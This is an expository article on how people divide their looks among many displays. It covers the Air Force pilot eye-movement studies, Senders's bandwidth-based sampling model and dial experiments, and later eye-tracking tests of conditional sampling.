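# How people divide attention among many displays and vehicles: sampling models from cockpit instruments to drone supervision

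## Why watching many displays is a sampling problem

A pilot flying in cloud cannot see the horizon. Heading, attitude, airspeed and altitude each have a separate dial, the engines have more, and the pilot can look at only one at a time. Research on visual sampling studies how people in this position divide their looks among the things they have to watch, how often they return to each, and what they miss in between. Engineers and psychologists have modeled this mathematically since the 1950s, first for aircraft cockpits and later, using the same ideas, to estimate how many drones or other uncrewed vehicles one person can supervise.

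Only the fovea, a small pit near the centre of the retina, gives vision sharp enough to read a pointer against a scale. It covers an area about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length, so a pilot cannot read two dials at opposite ends of a panel at the same time. The pilot looks at one, then at another, and pieces together the state of the aircraft from these samples.

A *channel* is one source of information that someone must watch, such as a dial, a display panel, or a whole vehicle. A *look* (a "fixation" in the older papers) is one visit of the eyes to a channel, and the *look duration* includes both the time the eyes take to get there and the time they stay. The *sampling rate* is the number of looks a channel receives per second. The *revisit interval* is the time between one look at a channel and the next look at it. If a pilot looks at a dial every four seconds, its sampling rate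 is 0.25 per second, and if each look lasts half a second, the dial takes up an eighth of the pilot's time.

A pilot flying by hand has to steer as well as watch the instruments. Much of the later work concerns *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals for automatic systems, monitors them and steps in when needed. A person supervising four drones on autopilot, for example, does less manual work but still has to keep looking from one display to another.

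### The single-channel assumption

The eyes can point in only one direction at a time. Most of the models make the stronger assumption that a person *attends* to only one source at a time, so other demands must wait, even if the sources are side by side or reach different senses. This is called the single-channel assumption. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) made the early case for it in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA.

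The idea goes back to astronomers, who used to time a star by watching it cross a line in the telescope while listening to a clock, and estimating the fraction of a tick at which it crossed. The method was precise, but each observer had his own constant error. In 1822 Friedrich Bessel suggested that observers could not compare a sight and a sound at the same instant, so one of the two impressions had to come late, by an amount that depended on the observer.

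In reaction-time experiments, Merkel found that people took 187 milliseconds to respond to a single known signal and 622 milliseconds when the signal could be any of ten, each with its own response. People therefore take longer to deal with a signal when there are more things it could have been, but this is rather indirect evidence for a single channel that can deal with only one signal at a time. Telford's experiments provided more direct evidence. When two signals followed each other too closely, the response to the second was delayed by as much as 150 milliseconds. Psychologists named this delay the psychological refractory period. Welford proposed that it occurs because the nervous system cannot organise two responses at once, so the second has to wait for the first.

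A delay of 150 milliseconds is short compared with the roughly half second it takes to look at a dial, so for dials spread over a panel, the assumption adds little to the limits the eyes already impose. The assumption matters more, but is also weakest, for sources close enough together to take in at one look, for sounds, and for whatever else the person is doing while looking.

Vision outside the fovea is too coarse for reading a scale but may still pick up a needle that has swung over. Clement, Graham and Best (1967), engineers who reanalysed the eye-movement data described below, noticed that one group of pilots never looked at the turn-and-bank indicator during instrument landing approaches. It sat directly under the gyro horizon, the dial that shows the aircraft's attitude. They thought some of the pilots might have seen the indicator from the corner of the eye while apparently looking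 at the gyro horizon, which would not appear in an eye-movement record as a look at the indicator.

If people process information through a single channel, presenting some of it through an additional sense, such as hearing, should not much increase the total they can process. According to Senders and colleagues, it doesn't, but it does make people less likely to miss a signal during a long watch. They suggested that attention may switch between the senses involuntarily. In any case, a buzzer, unlike a dial, can alert an operator who is looking elsewhere.

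With practice, people can also appear to do two things at once. In 1887 Paulhan recited one familiar poem aloud while writing out another, with hardly any interference, and he could do simple multiplication while reciting. Harder tasks slowed down. The psychologist Donald Hebb later objected that the unity of attention "has been exaggerated", since people argue while driving a car and neither seems possible without attention. The standard reply is that people alternate rapidly between the two tasks. That may well be right, but if the alternation can be as fast as the theory requires, everyday feats like these can never count as evidence against it. Crossman proposed a weaker version that is easier to defend, with one central channel for *new* information from outside and feedback from a person's own actions sometimes processed in parallel.

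Senders and colleagues meant their theory for an operator at peak load, who has almost too much to do. The single-channel assumption is a reasonable approximation for a busy person reading separate instruments, but it is less reliable for someone who has time to spare or alarms to listen for.

### The Air Force eye-movement studies

The first large body of data on where such people look came from the US Air Force. From 1949 to 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts, with Richard Jones, John Milton and others at the Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, filmed pilots' eyes in flight. They wanted to know how often pilots checked each instrument, how long each check lasted, and what share of the available time each instrument took.

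For *Eye Fixations of Aircraft Pilots*, the third report in the series, Fitts, Jones and Milton (1949) recorded forty pilots flying ground-controlled approaches, in which a controller on the ground talks the pilot down by radio. The pilots had 700 to 5,000 hours of flying time. A hood blocked each man's view of everything but the panel, and a safety pilot was on board. A 35-millimetre camera running at eight frames a second filmed the pilot's face in a mirror fixed among the flight instruments. Each pilot made two approaches, and the camera ran for thirty seconds at about four and a half miles from touchdown and again at one and a half.

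Assistants then went through the film frame by frame, comparing it with reference photographs of the same pilot looking at each instrument. They counted a run of frames on one instrument as one look. The method was crude by later standards, since a glance shorter than an eighth of a second could fall between two frames, but the readings were fairly dependable. For a later study in the series, *Fixations During Day and Night GCA Approaches*, Milton, McIntosh and Cole (1952) had two people read every film independently. The two readers named the same instrument on about 90 percent of frames, and on more than 99 percent after they reviewed their disagreements together.

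The forty pilots averaged 93 looks a minute, and each look lasted 0.67 seconds on average. The table gives Fitts and colleagues' figures for each instrument. The last column is sixty seconds divided by the number of looks.

| Instrument | Looks per minute | Mean look duration (seconds) | Average revisit interval (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional gyro (heading) | 33.3 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Gyro horizon (attitude) | 20.6 | 0.56 | 2.9 |
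| Airspeed indicator | 18.2 | 0.57 | 3.3 |
| Vertical speed indicator | 6.2 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| Altimeter | 4.7 | 0.39 | 13 |
| Turn-and-bank indicator | 3.2 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Engine instruments (as one group) | 2.6 | 0.88 | 23 |

The pilots spent 49 percent of their time looking at the directional gyro. Together, the directional gyro, gyro horizon and airspeed indicator took up 85 percent of their time, and no other instrument took up more than 5 percent. More experienced pilots did not look significantly more often or for longer than less experienced ones.

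The instrument pilots looked at most depended on the task. On approaches where they followed a radio beam instead of a controller's spoken instructions, they looked at the cross-pointer most often and for the longest each time. The cross-pointer shows how far the aircraft has strayed from the beam. Across the manoeuvres they reviewed, Clement and colleagues took half a second as a reasonable figure for a look at a flight instrument. They put a look at the engine group at about a second, but that group had nine dials, so one look may well have taken in more than one dial.

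The Air Force researchers proposed that the frequency of looks indicates how important an instrument is, and that the length of a look indicates how difficult the instrument is to check and interpret. Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969) quote this interpretation at length in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*.

The second half of this claim has decent support. On their second approach, the pilots' mean look at the directional gyro lengthened from 0.85 seconds at the far point to 1.01 seconds at the near one. Fitts and colleagues supposed that a pilot close to the runway tries to hold his heading more tightly and so must read the dial more exactly. Milton and colleagues filmed fifteen instructor pilots by infrared light and found that looks at the airspeed and vertical speed indicators also lasted significantly longer at night, probably because the cockpit was dim. The pilots made 81 looks a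 minute at night, compared with 99 by day.

How often pilots look at an instrument is a less reliable measure of its importance. The same fifteen pilots also flew with a rearranged panel, which put the vertical speed indicator next to the much-used directional gyro. By day they looked at the vertical speed indicator 23 times a minute, against 6 on the standard panel. Position can't explain the whole increase, because the Air Force's instrument school had meanwhile begun to stress that dial in training. The cross-pointer is clearer evidence that pilots don't look only at what is useful. It was switched off during these approaches, but it was in the middle of the new panel, and pilots still glanced at it once or twice a minute. The altimeter, by contrast, got surprisingly little attention. It ranked sixth of seven instruments by time spent looking, even though the pilots were descending blind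 towards a runway. Fitts and colleagues warned that having a safety pilot on board may have made the pilots less anxious about hitting the ground.

People also look at a dial for different reasons. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, a later paper on cockpits, lists several, including checking the effect of a control movement, reacting to an alert and trying to make sense of an unexpected reading. A count of looks does not distinguish between these reasons.

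We also can't tell from the counts how hard-pressed the pilots were. Ninety-three looks of 0.67 seconds fill a minute completely, but looks would fill the minute on an easy flight too, because open eyes are always pointing at something. Clement and colleagues found that on the standard panel the average look was much longer in straight and level flight than in other manoeuvres. They guessed that the pilots had time to spare. Part of any look may therefore be spare time, and we can't separate that from the time the pilot needed using the film.

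To separate them, one would have to know how the dials were moving. A pointer that moves quickly should need more looks than one that hardly moves, and a pilot who must read it precisely should need longer looks. By 1955 John Senders had proposed a theory along these lines, based on a theorem about how often one must sample a varying signal. But the camera had filmed the pilots' eyes and not the panel. Senders and colleagues wrote in their 1969 report that the Air Force results could not test the theory without a record of the signals.

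Clement and colleagues later tried to fill the gap by calculating how fast each reading would have varied, given the aircraft's dynamics and ordinary air turbulence. They had no record of the speeds and altitudes flown. They also had to use the pilots' look frequencies and durations as inputs, so the calculation already contained part of what it was supposed to explain. They admitted that this was something of a "bootstrap" operation. They found no single relation between how fast a signal varied and how often pilots looked at it, but with these flaws in the method, that is only weak evidence against a theory that predicts one. A proper test required dials whose signals the experimenter controlled.

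Designers had practical reasons to want a model of how people watch displays. Senders complained in the 1950s that every proposal for another instrument raised the fear of overloading the pilot's eyes, and that nobody could confirm or dismiss the fear without estimating both the load a person can carry and the load a particular panel imposes. Designers could build the cockpit or a simulator, give the pilot an extra task and see how badly he did it, but by then much of the design was settled. A model might let them predict overload from the specifications.

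A person watching a single channel without distractions should catch nearly every event on it. With two unrelated channels, one will sooner or later need a look while the person is watching the other, and it will have to wait. In 1969 Senders and colleagues set the probability of failure equal to the probability that two or more signals need attention at once. This overestimates failure, because a pointer that has drifted out of limits will often still be there half a second later. The delay causes a failure only if it outlasts the time in which a response could still help.

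## Senders's dial experiments and the sampling theorem

In Senders's theory, the speed of a pointer determines how many times per second a person must look at it, and the precision of the reading determines how long each look must last.

### Bandwidth and the sampling theorem

Adding together sine waves, which are smooth swings back and forth at steady rates, can reproduce any pointer movement, however irregular. A dial's *bandwidth* is the frequency of the fastest wave needed, in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). If a dial has a bandwidth of 0.5 Hz, its fastest wave takes two seconds to complete one cycle. A fuel gauge that barely moves in a minute has a much lower bandwidth than an attitude dial in rough air.

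If a needle swings steadily back and forth once every two seconds, someone who looks exactly every two seconds will find it in the same place each time and may conclude that it is stuck. Someone who looks every 1.9 seconds will think it is creeping slowly. Both look too seldom to tell the real movement from a slower one, which requires looking more than twice per back-and-forth swing.

The *sampling theorem*, which Claude Shannon set out in the 1940s, extends this to irregular signals. If a signal contains no frequencies above W hertz, 2W evenly spaced samples a second are enough to reconstruct it completely, including its values between samples.

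Senders imagined an ideal observer who looks at every dial on the panel often enough to reconstruct its signal. This observer must look at a dial of bandwidth W at least 2W times a second. A 0.48 Hz dial needs about one look a second, and a 0.03 Hz dial needs one about every 17 seconds. The rate doesn't depend on the size of the swings or the importance of the dial.

Real people can't meet the theorem's conditions. It assumes exact readings at regular times, and the reconstruction uses samples from both before and after each moment. A pilot who wants to know his airspeed now has only earlier looks to go on. On the other hand, a person may see how fast a pointer is moving as well as where it is. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) point out in *Visual sampling processes revisited* that with exact readings of both, W looks a second would be enough. 2W is therefore a reasonable first guess for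 a human observer, but not a strict minimum.

### The load from one dial

To work out how long a look should take, Senders needed a measure of how much the person learns from it. Reading a continuously moving pointer with no error at all would take an infinite amount of information, so one has to specify how much error is acceptable. Let A be the typical size of the signal's swings and E the permitted error, both as root-mean-square values, a kind of average. For random noise with equal power at every frequency up to W, Shannon had shown that the signal generates

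W log₂(A²/E²) = 2W log₂(A/E) bits per second,

where one bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. An observer who takes 2W looks a second must therefore take in log₂(A/E) bits at each look. If the swings are eight times as large as the permitted error, that is three bits. Halving the permitted error adds one more.

Merkel's reaction times had risen with the number of signals that might appear. In the early 1950s Hick and Hyman found that reaction time grows with the information in the signal, and in some conditions the relationship was a straight line. Senders assumed that the same holds for reading a dial:

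look duration = K log₂(A/E) + C.

K is the time a person needs per bit. C is a fixed time per look, which covers the eye movement and the shortest possible look. Senders and colleagues thought five bits a second was a reasonable speed for this kind of task, which makes K 0.2 seconds.

The *attentional load* of a dial, meaning the fraction of the observer's time that it requires, is the sampling rate times the look duration:

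load = 2W × [K log₂(A/E) + C].

A dial with a bandwidth of 0.2 Hz and swings eight times the permitted error needs 0.4 looks a second. If C is 0.1 seconds, each look lasts 0.7 seconds, so the dial takes up 28 percent of the observer's time. Reading it twice as precisely raises the load to 36 percent, while doubling the pointer's speed instead raises it to 56 percent. Under this model, a designer can therefore ask for quite a lot more precision with a modest increase in the observer's load, but fast pointers increase it much more.

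Looking more often than 2W wastes time. Successive readings then overlap, so each look gives less new information and takes less time to read. The total reading time stays the same, but the observer also spends the fixed time C on every extra look.

Senders calculated the load of a whole panel by adding up the loads of its dials. By this measure, a designer should add another instrument only if the total would still be less than one. To work out the new instrument's load, the designer can estimate W and A from the aircraft's dynamics, and E from what the pilot has to do with the reading.

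The rule depends on averages, so an observer can still need to look at two dials at the same moment, even on a panel with a total load of 0.7.

### How much bandwidth fills a person's time

The average length of a look gives a quick estimate of the limit without information theory. From all the experiments he knew of, Senders put this length at about 0.40 seconds for aircraft-type dials, including the move from one dial to the next. A person can then make at most 1/0.40 = 2.5 looks a second. Every hertz of bandwidth requires two looks a second, so the observer runs out of time when the bandwidths of all the dials add up to 2.5/2 = 1.25 Hz.

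Senders and colleagues called this a crude estimate, and it depends heavily on the figure of 0.40 seconds per look. The forty pilots Fitts filmed averaged 0.67 seconds per look, which allows only 1.5 looks a second and lowers the limit to 0.75 Hz. Clement and colleagues used 0.5 seconds for flight instruments, which gives a limit of 1 Hz.

The calculation also gives the same result however a given total bandwidth is divided among the dials. Two dials of 0.6 Hz and forty dials of 0.03 Hz both total 1.2 Hz, so they should keep an observer equally busy.

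### Predicting the next dial

Senders also predicted the order in which people look at dials. He assumed that each dial's chance of getting the next look equals its share of all looks, whichever dial the person is looking at now. If dials a and b get shares P(a) and P(b), the probability of a move from a to b is P(a) × P(b), and the probability of a move between them in either direction is 2 × P(a) × P(b).

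On this assumption the person will sometimes choose the same dial twice in a row. The eyes don't move, so the film shows one long look instead of two short ones. This happens most with the fastest dials, since they have the largest shares. The model therefore needs a correction before it is compared with the film. At a dial with share P, the camera should record only 2W × (1 − P) looks a second, and the average recorded look should be 1/(1 − P) times as long as a single look.

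In 1964, Senders used six dials with bandwidths of 0.48, 0.32, 0.20, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 Hz, or 1.20 Hz in total. The fastest dial has 40 percent of the total bandwidth, so it should get 40 percent of the looks, and 40 percent of those should immediately follow another look at the same dial. Over the whole panel, 27 percent of looks should be repeats of this kind, which don't show up on film. Of the moves that show up, 29 percent should be between the two fastest dials.

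This part of the theory requires data on the pilots' looks but not on the instrument signals, so Senders could test it on the Air Force data after all. Senders and colleagues used the pilots' look frequencies to calculate how often their eyes should have moved between each pair of instruments, then compared the results with the moves on film. The match was inexact, but they judged that a designer would have arranged the instruments the same way using either set of numbers. The result is useful for laying out a panel, but it is only a weak test of the rest of the theory, because the calculation used measured look frequencies instead of predicting them.

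The sampling theorem calls for regular samples, but an observer who picks the next dial at random leaves irregular gaps. If the 0.48 Hz dial gets each look with a probability of 40 percent, there is a 22 percent chance that the next three looks all go elsewhere. At 2.4 looks a second, that leaves more than one and a half seconds between looks at a dial that should be sampled every 1.04 seconds. The average rate is right, but the observer can no longer reconstruct the signal. Senders replied that dials with different bandwidths rarely allow a perfectly regular schedule anyway.

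### Four dials in 1954, six in 1964

Senders first tested the theory in 1954, on five undergraduates. Each watched four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a set value. They did this for an hour a day over 30 days, and a camera filmed their eyes for three minutes of each hour. Eisma and colleagues give the resulting line as

looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W,

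with a correlation of 0.98. So the students looked at the dials almost in proportion to bandwidth, and somewhat more often than the theory required. If these are all looks that the camera saw, they add up to about 3.1 a second over the four dials, well above the supposed maximum of 2.5.

Ten years later, NASA paid for a larger set of experiments. Senders and colleagues sat five final-year students from Belmont High School in front of six electrical meters, arranged in two rows of three. Neighbouring meters were about 12 degrees apart, too far for the students to read two at once. Each needle moved on a scale from −50 to +50, driven by a tape recording of many sine waves added together, so its movement looked roughly random. The students pressed a silent switch whenever any needle went above +40 or below −40.

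The students trained for an hour a day over ten days, in ten-minute stretches with two-minute rests. The experimenters told them that their bonuses would depend on how close their count of such excursions came to the true number, but assigned the bonuses at random and gave the students no feedback. After the training, a camera running at twelve frames a second filmed each student for about eleven minutes.

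The total bandwidth of 1.20 Hz was just below the calculated limit, so the students should have been almost fully occupied. Two of the five recordings were unusable for this test because one student's fastest meter had failed and the camera ran at the wrong speed for another. That left about 33 minutes of film from three students, with some 4,000 looks.

| Bandwidth W (Hz) | Predicted looks per second (2W) | Recorded looks per second | Recorded rate corrected for repeats |
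|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.494 | 0.823 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.435 | 0.596 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.353 | 0.425 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.284 | 0.316 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.236 | 0.246 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.215 | 0.221 |

The students looked more often at faster dials, as predicted, but the differences between dials were much smaller than the theory required. They looked at the fastest dial 14 percent less often than the theory required and at the slowest almost four times as often as it required. The best straight line through the corrected rates is 1.34W + 0.169, whereas the theory requires 2W. Senders and colleagues' graph gives the intercept as 1.69, which must be a misplaced decimal point, because with that intercept the students would have made nearly twelve looks a second.

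The result came from only three people, but it held up in a later test in the series. That test used the same bandwidths but replaced one meter with a two-state indicator. This time all five students provided usable film, and the slope was 1.31.

Even a slope of 1.34 may be too high, because it depends on the correction for repeats. To correct the rate for the fastest dial, Senders and his colleagues assumed that it got 40 percent of the looks, in line with its bandwidth, but even the corrected figures give it only 31 percent. If the repeats are instead calculated from the shares that the recorded looks imply, still assuming random order, the slope falls to about 1.0. With no correction, it is 0.64.

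The lengths of the looks are another reason for caution. If 40 percent of looks at the fastest dial were repeats, the average recorded look at it should have been about 1.7 times as long as a single look. At the slowest dial, repeats should have made hardly any difference. Yet the recorded looks averaged 0.49 seconds at the fastest dial and 0.42 at the slowest. Either the students looked twice in a row at the fast dial less often than expected by chance, or their single looks at it were unusually short. Senders and his colleagues preferred the second explanation, because the needles moved rather predictably and a short look might have been enough, but the film can't show which is right.

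The extra looks at slow dials matter for larger panels. The fitted line gives every dial about 0.17 looks a second, or one every six seconds, plus an amount that rises with its bandwidth. Forty dials of 0.03 Hz would then need more than eight looks a second, which is impossible, even though their total bandwidth is below the limit. People watching forty slow dials would presumably look at each one less often than these students did, but the number of channels still seems likely to add to the load, and the theory has no term for that.

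### The meter that failed

The failure of one student's 0.48 Hz meter created an unplanned experiment. After ten hours of practice, she was used to that needle moving faster than any other, but it didn't move at all during the filming. Senders and colleagues noticed the failure only afterwards.

According to the theory, a needle that never moves has a bandwidth of zero and needs no looks. The student whose meter did not work looked at it 20 times in the first minute, compared with about 30 looks a minute for the students whose meter worked. Over the next eight minutes she looked 12, 9, 5, 6, 2, 3, 1 and 1 times, and in the tenth minute not at all. Senders and his colleagues compared this to extinction, the gradual disappearance of a learned response once it stops bringing a reward.

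So how often people look at a dial seems to depend on the bandwidth they expect, which they have to learn by watching the dial, and they take minutes to adjust when it changes. This result comes from one student on one occasion, and the researchers wanted to know whether others would behave the same way. But the decline is large and fairly steady, and it is hard to think of a reason for it other than changing expectations.

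The five working meters had a total bandwidth of only 0.72 Hz and should have needed 1.44 looks a second, but she made 2.24. Many of the looks she no longer gave the dead meter went to the others, which each got about 0.2 to 0.3 more looks a second than predicted. The slowest meter gained as much as any. As with the pilots in level flight, counting her looks would have overstated how busy she needed to be.

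### Why people looked too often at slow dials

Senders and colleagues offered several explanations for the shallow slope, the simplest of which is forgetting. At the predicted rate, the students would have had to remember the slowest dial's reading for 17 seconds while reading other dials dozens of times. During that time, they become less sure of the needle's position, both because it moves and because they forget where it was. They therefore have to look again sooner. If they have no time to spare, they have to look at the fast dials less often.

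This would also help explain why the slope was steeper in 1954. The slowest dial then had a bandwidth of 0.08 Hz and needed a look about every six seconds, which left less time to forget its reading. But none of the experiments measured the students' memory of the readings.

They also suspected that the students might have learned to anticipate the signals, because a sum of sine waves has a pendulum-like regularity. A student who could predict a fast needle could look at it less often and would have time left for the slow ones.

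Another possibility was that the signals differed in power. The experimenters had tried to adjust the meters so that every needle would swing about equally far, but the adjustment wasn't perfect. A fast needle with slightly smaller swings goes beyond the limit of 40 less often, so people need to look at it less. They need to look more often at a slow needle if its swings are slightly larger. By the time they wrote the report, Senders and his colleagues thought that how often people look depends most on how far away the limit is relative to the size of the swings.

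People may also use the needle's speed, which is easy to see on a fast dial and hard to see on a slow one. This would reduce the number of looks needed mainly for fast dials, which fits the shallow slope of 1964. But as Eisma and colleagues note, it can't explain why the four-dial experiment gave a much steeper slope.

The researchers tested only one of these explanations, the predictability of the signals. They replaced the sine waves with filtered electronic noise, which has no such regularity, and used bandwidths of 0.64, 0.32, 0.16, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 Hz. The total, 1.26 Hz, was almost the same as before, but the students called the new signals "much harder" and said they were more tired after an hour. They spent about half a percent of the time looking at something other than the dials, compared with about 5 percent in the other experiments.

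Senders and colleagues had analysed the films of two students when they wrote the report. A line through the students' corrected rates has a slope of about 1.54, closer to 2 than before. The fastest dial came within 10 percent of its predicted rate, but the slowest still got more than four times as many looks as predicted. So predictability probably explains part of the shortfall on fast dials, but it doesn't explain the extra looks at slow ones. The comparison is rough because there were only two students and the bandwidths were different, and the correction for repeats raises this slope too.

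### Precision and related dials

The theory's account of look duration got much less support. In the main test, every needle had the same limits and nearly the same swings, so the theory predicted that all single looks would be equally long. The test therefore could not show whether more precise readings take more time. Two other experiments in the series were designed to test this.

Senders and colleagues had planned to vary the required precision by moving the limit, but they realised that this would change how often the needle reached the limit rather than how exactly a person had to read it. They also considered having the students call out each reading to a set accuracy, but speech is much too slow to keep up with the eyes. They instead ran one combined experiment with four students and four dials, and covered two of the scales with new ones marked only at 0, 25 and 50. On those two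 dials, judging whether a needle had passed 40 should have taken longer.

The students thought that it did, but on film they looked at the sparsely marked dials less often than at the others, and for no longer each time. The researchers considered the experiment a failure and suspected, among other things, that the students were bored after two months. Nothing in the 1964 results therefore supports the term K log₂(A/E), which the formula for the load depends on.

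Adding up the loads of separate dials also assumes that their readings are independent. On a real aircraft many readings are related, so looking at one instrument should reduce the need to look at another. To measure this reduction, Senders and colleagues gave two of the six meters signals with a correlation of 0.9. The five trained students spent only about 7 percent less time on this pair than the researchers expected for two independent 0.20 Hz dials, and just one student noticed that the two were related.

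Simple addition is roughly accurate for unfamiliar dials with no meaning. Pilots know how their instruments relate to one another, and Senders and his colleagues expected them to make more use of those relationships.

### Detecting extremes instead of reconstructing signals

The sampling theorem is about reconstructing a signal, but the students only had to notice when a needle went past 40. Senders admitted this in the 1966 report and added that most people who watch instruments for a living have a similar task. They do what he called check-reading, which means making sure a value is still within its limits.

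For check-reading, bandwidth alone can't determine how often to look. If the limit is so far out that the needle never reaches it, the person doesn't need to look at all, however fast the needle moves. If the needle often comes close to the limit, even a slow dial needs frequent looks. A person can also reasonably wait longer after seeing the needle near the middle of its scale than after seeing it near the limit. Senders and colleagues worked out some mathematical versions of this idea. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) calls these the conditional sampling model, as distinct from Senders's periodic and random models.

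Senders argued that the students of 1954 came so close to the theory because all four signals had the same power and the same limits, so the students had to look at each signal in proportion to its bandwidth. Playing a recording of a needle's movement at twice the speed doubles its bandwidth, and the needle then passes the limit twice as often and stays beyond it for half as long each time. A person who wants to catch the same share of these excursions has to look about twice as often, whatever method they use.

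Almost any sensible theory would predict a straight line through zero for these dials. The sampling theorem also predicts a slope of 2, and the experiments gave 2.4, 1.3 and 1.5. The experiments are good evidence that people look more often at dials that change faster, without being told to, but poor evidence that they look as often as the theorem requires.

Senders and colleagues tried to separate reading from detecting by replacing the 0.12 Hz meter with a two-state indicator, which showed only whether the signal was beyond the limit. Students who had been using the needle's position and speed to predict when it would pass the limit would now have to look more often, while those who had only been checking the limit could look as often as before, or less. The average rate of looking fell slightly, but the students differed a lot. Three of the five looked at the indicator much less often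 than at a needle, and one looked at it much more. Senders and colleagues thought that each student might have adopted a personal attitude to the indicator, and that clearer instructions might have made them more alike.

The 1966 report gives no detection scores, which is its most important gap for anyone who wants to know when an observer becomes overloaded. The students pressed a switch for every excursion they noticed, but the researchers published only how often and how long the students looked. The 1.25 Hz limit is therefore only the point where an ideal observer has no time left. Real observers may start missing excursions well below that limit or cope somewhat above it.

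In 1954 the students' look rates settled after two or three hours of practice, but their detection kept improving until about 20 hours, which hints that looking and detecting are different skills. In 1964 the researchers were interested mainly in the looks, so they filmed after ten hours of practice, when the students were probably still getting better at detecting.

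## What later eye tracking showed about the dial task

An observer who samples at regular intervals, as the sampling theorem requires, ignores how near the pointer was to its limit at the last look. In his 1983 doctoral thesis, Senders gave the example of someone reading beside a swimming pool while a baby crawls on the grass. The reader wants to keep reading but has to look up before the baby reaches the water. How soon the reader must look up depends on how close the baby was to the pool at the last glance, which way it was heading and how active it is.

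*Conditional sampling* means deciding when to look at a dial again based on what the last look showed. Senders and colleagues worked out a rule for it in 1966, but nobody recorded eye movements and pointer positions together on the six-dial task until half a century later.

### When to look again

The rule needs a measure of how long a reading stays useful. That measure is the *autocorrelation*, r(t), the correlation between the pointer's position now and t seconds later. It starts at 1 and, for an irregular signal, falls towards zero, more quickly for faster pointers.

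Suppose that the pointer's positions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the observer reads the position exactly but can't see how fast the pointer is moving. If the reading is Y, measured from the pointer's mean, then t seconds later

expected position = r(t) × Y

variance = (1 − r(t)²) × σ².

Right after the look, the pointer is almost certainly still near Y. As r(t) falls, the expected position drifts back to the mean and the uncertainty grows, until the old reading no longer helps predict the pointer's position.

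The observer decides what chance of the pointer being over the limit is acceptable, and looks again when the chance reaches that level. If the limit is L and the accepted chance is 1 percent, the time to look is when L lies 2.33 standard deviations above the expected position:

L = r(t)Y + 2.33σ√(1 − r(t)²).

In an example with made-up numbers, r(t) = exp(−t/10 s), so the correlation falls to 0.37 after ten seconds, and the limit is two standard deviations above the mean. An observer who last saw the pointer at its mean can wait about 6.7 seconds before looking again. If the pointer was one standard deviation above the mean, the wait is about 1.3 seconds. At one and a half standard deviations above, it is 0.3 seconds, so the observer might as well stay on the dial. At one standard deviation below the mean, it is almost 14 seconds.

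Doubling the pointer's speed would halve all these times, so bandwidth still matters. But the same dial can need another look after one second or after fourteen, and the time also depends heavily on how high a chance of the pointer being over the limit the observer accepts. This pointer is over the limit 2.3 percent of the time, so an observer who accepts a 3 percent chance and sees the pointer at its mean never has to look at it again.

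The rule also understates the risk of missing something, because it gives only the chance that the pointer is over the limit at a particular moment. It leaves out the chance that the pointer went over and came back while the observer was looking elsewhere.

Senders and colleagues offered alternatives that don't require the observer to choose what chance of the pointer being over the limit to accept. One is to look when the pointer is most likely to be over the limit. For a reading between the mean and the limit, this is when r(t) = Y/L. Another is to look once the chance has risen to what it would be for a pointer nobody had looked at, which happens when r(t) = 2LY/(L² + Y²). In the illustration, an observer who last saw the pointer one standard deviation above its mean would wait 6.9 seconds under the first rule and 2.2 seconds under the second, compared with 1.3 seconds under the 1 percent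 rule. Conditional sampling is therefore a family of rules, and the waiting times they give can differ by a factor of five.

Testing any of them requires knowing what the pointer showed at each look, but in 1964 the camera filmed only the students' eyes. Senders wrote in his thesis that nobody could tell whether the idea had any merit without records of both the eyes and the pointer.

### Recording eyes and pointers together

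In 2018 Eisma and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students. The dials appeared on a computer screen, with the same bandwidths Senders had used and nearly the same spacing. An eye tracker recorded each student's gaze 2,000 times a second. The students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line on its dial, in either direction. Their only practice was 20 seconds with a single dial.

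The dashed line was at the pointer's mean position, whereas Senders had put his limits far out on both sides. As a result, the six pointers together crossed their lines about once a second, and a pointer needed attention most urgently near the middle of its swing, where Senders's needles had been safest.

Despite these differences, the students divided their looks almost exactly as Senders's had:

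looks per second = 0.20 + 0.64W.

For Senders's six-dial experiments combined, the line is 0.18 + 0.61W. In both lines, several looks in a row at one dial count as a single look, with no correction for repeats. The relation between bandwidth and looking evidently holds beyond the five high-school students. Eisma and colleagues said they could not establish why the two lines agree so well when the limits and the amount of practice were so different.

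Looks also lasted longer at faster dials, rising from about 0.4 seconds at the slowest to 0.6 at the fastest. Senders had predicted this because consecutive looks at the same dial would be recorded as one long look, but his own measurements were too rough to settle it. The new data don't prove that these repeats are the reason, because people may also stay on a dial when they can see its pointer is about to cross the threshold.

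Senders thought his theory would apply only after observers had learned the bandwidths ("No novices need apply"). The Delft students were novices, yet they looked more at the fast dials within the first 15 seconds of a video. Practice made little difference, with a slope of 0.61 in the first video they watched and 0.68 in the last.

Eisma and colleagues used both records to check what the pointers were doing when students looked at them. A student was two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. Students also looked more at pointers that were moving fast. When the pointer of a slow dial briefly moved at 40 degrees a second, they looked at it about as much as at a fast dial. People therefore don't sample dials periodically, since looking at regular intervals can't produce this pattern.

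That does not confirm the 1966 rule, which is about where the pointer was at the *previous* look, whereas Eisma and colleagues related looks to where it was at the time. Some of the effect must come from people staying on a dial after seeing its pointer near the line. Movement attracted looks whether the pointer was approaching the line or leaving it. This is easier to explain if people noticed the movement in their peripheral vision than if they were calculating when the pointer would next cross the line.

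Senders had reason to know that people could read a dial without looking directly at it. In 1955 he and two colleagues had found that people could distinguish pointer settings 45 degrees apart almost perfectly with the dial as much as 40 degrees from the line of sight. For the 1964 experiments he chose thin needles and wide spacing to prevent this. In a pilot test with larger dials and bright red upright lines, one person did the task satisfactorily while looking only at the centre of the screen.

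### Where the dials are

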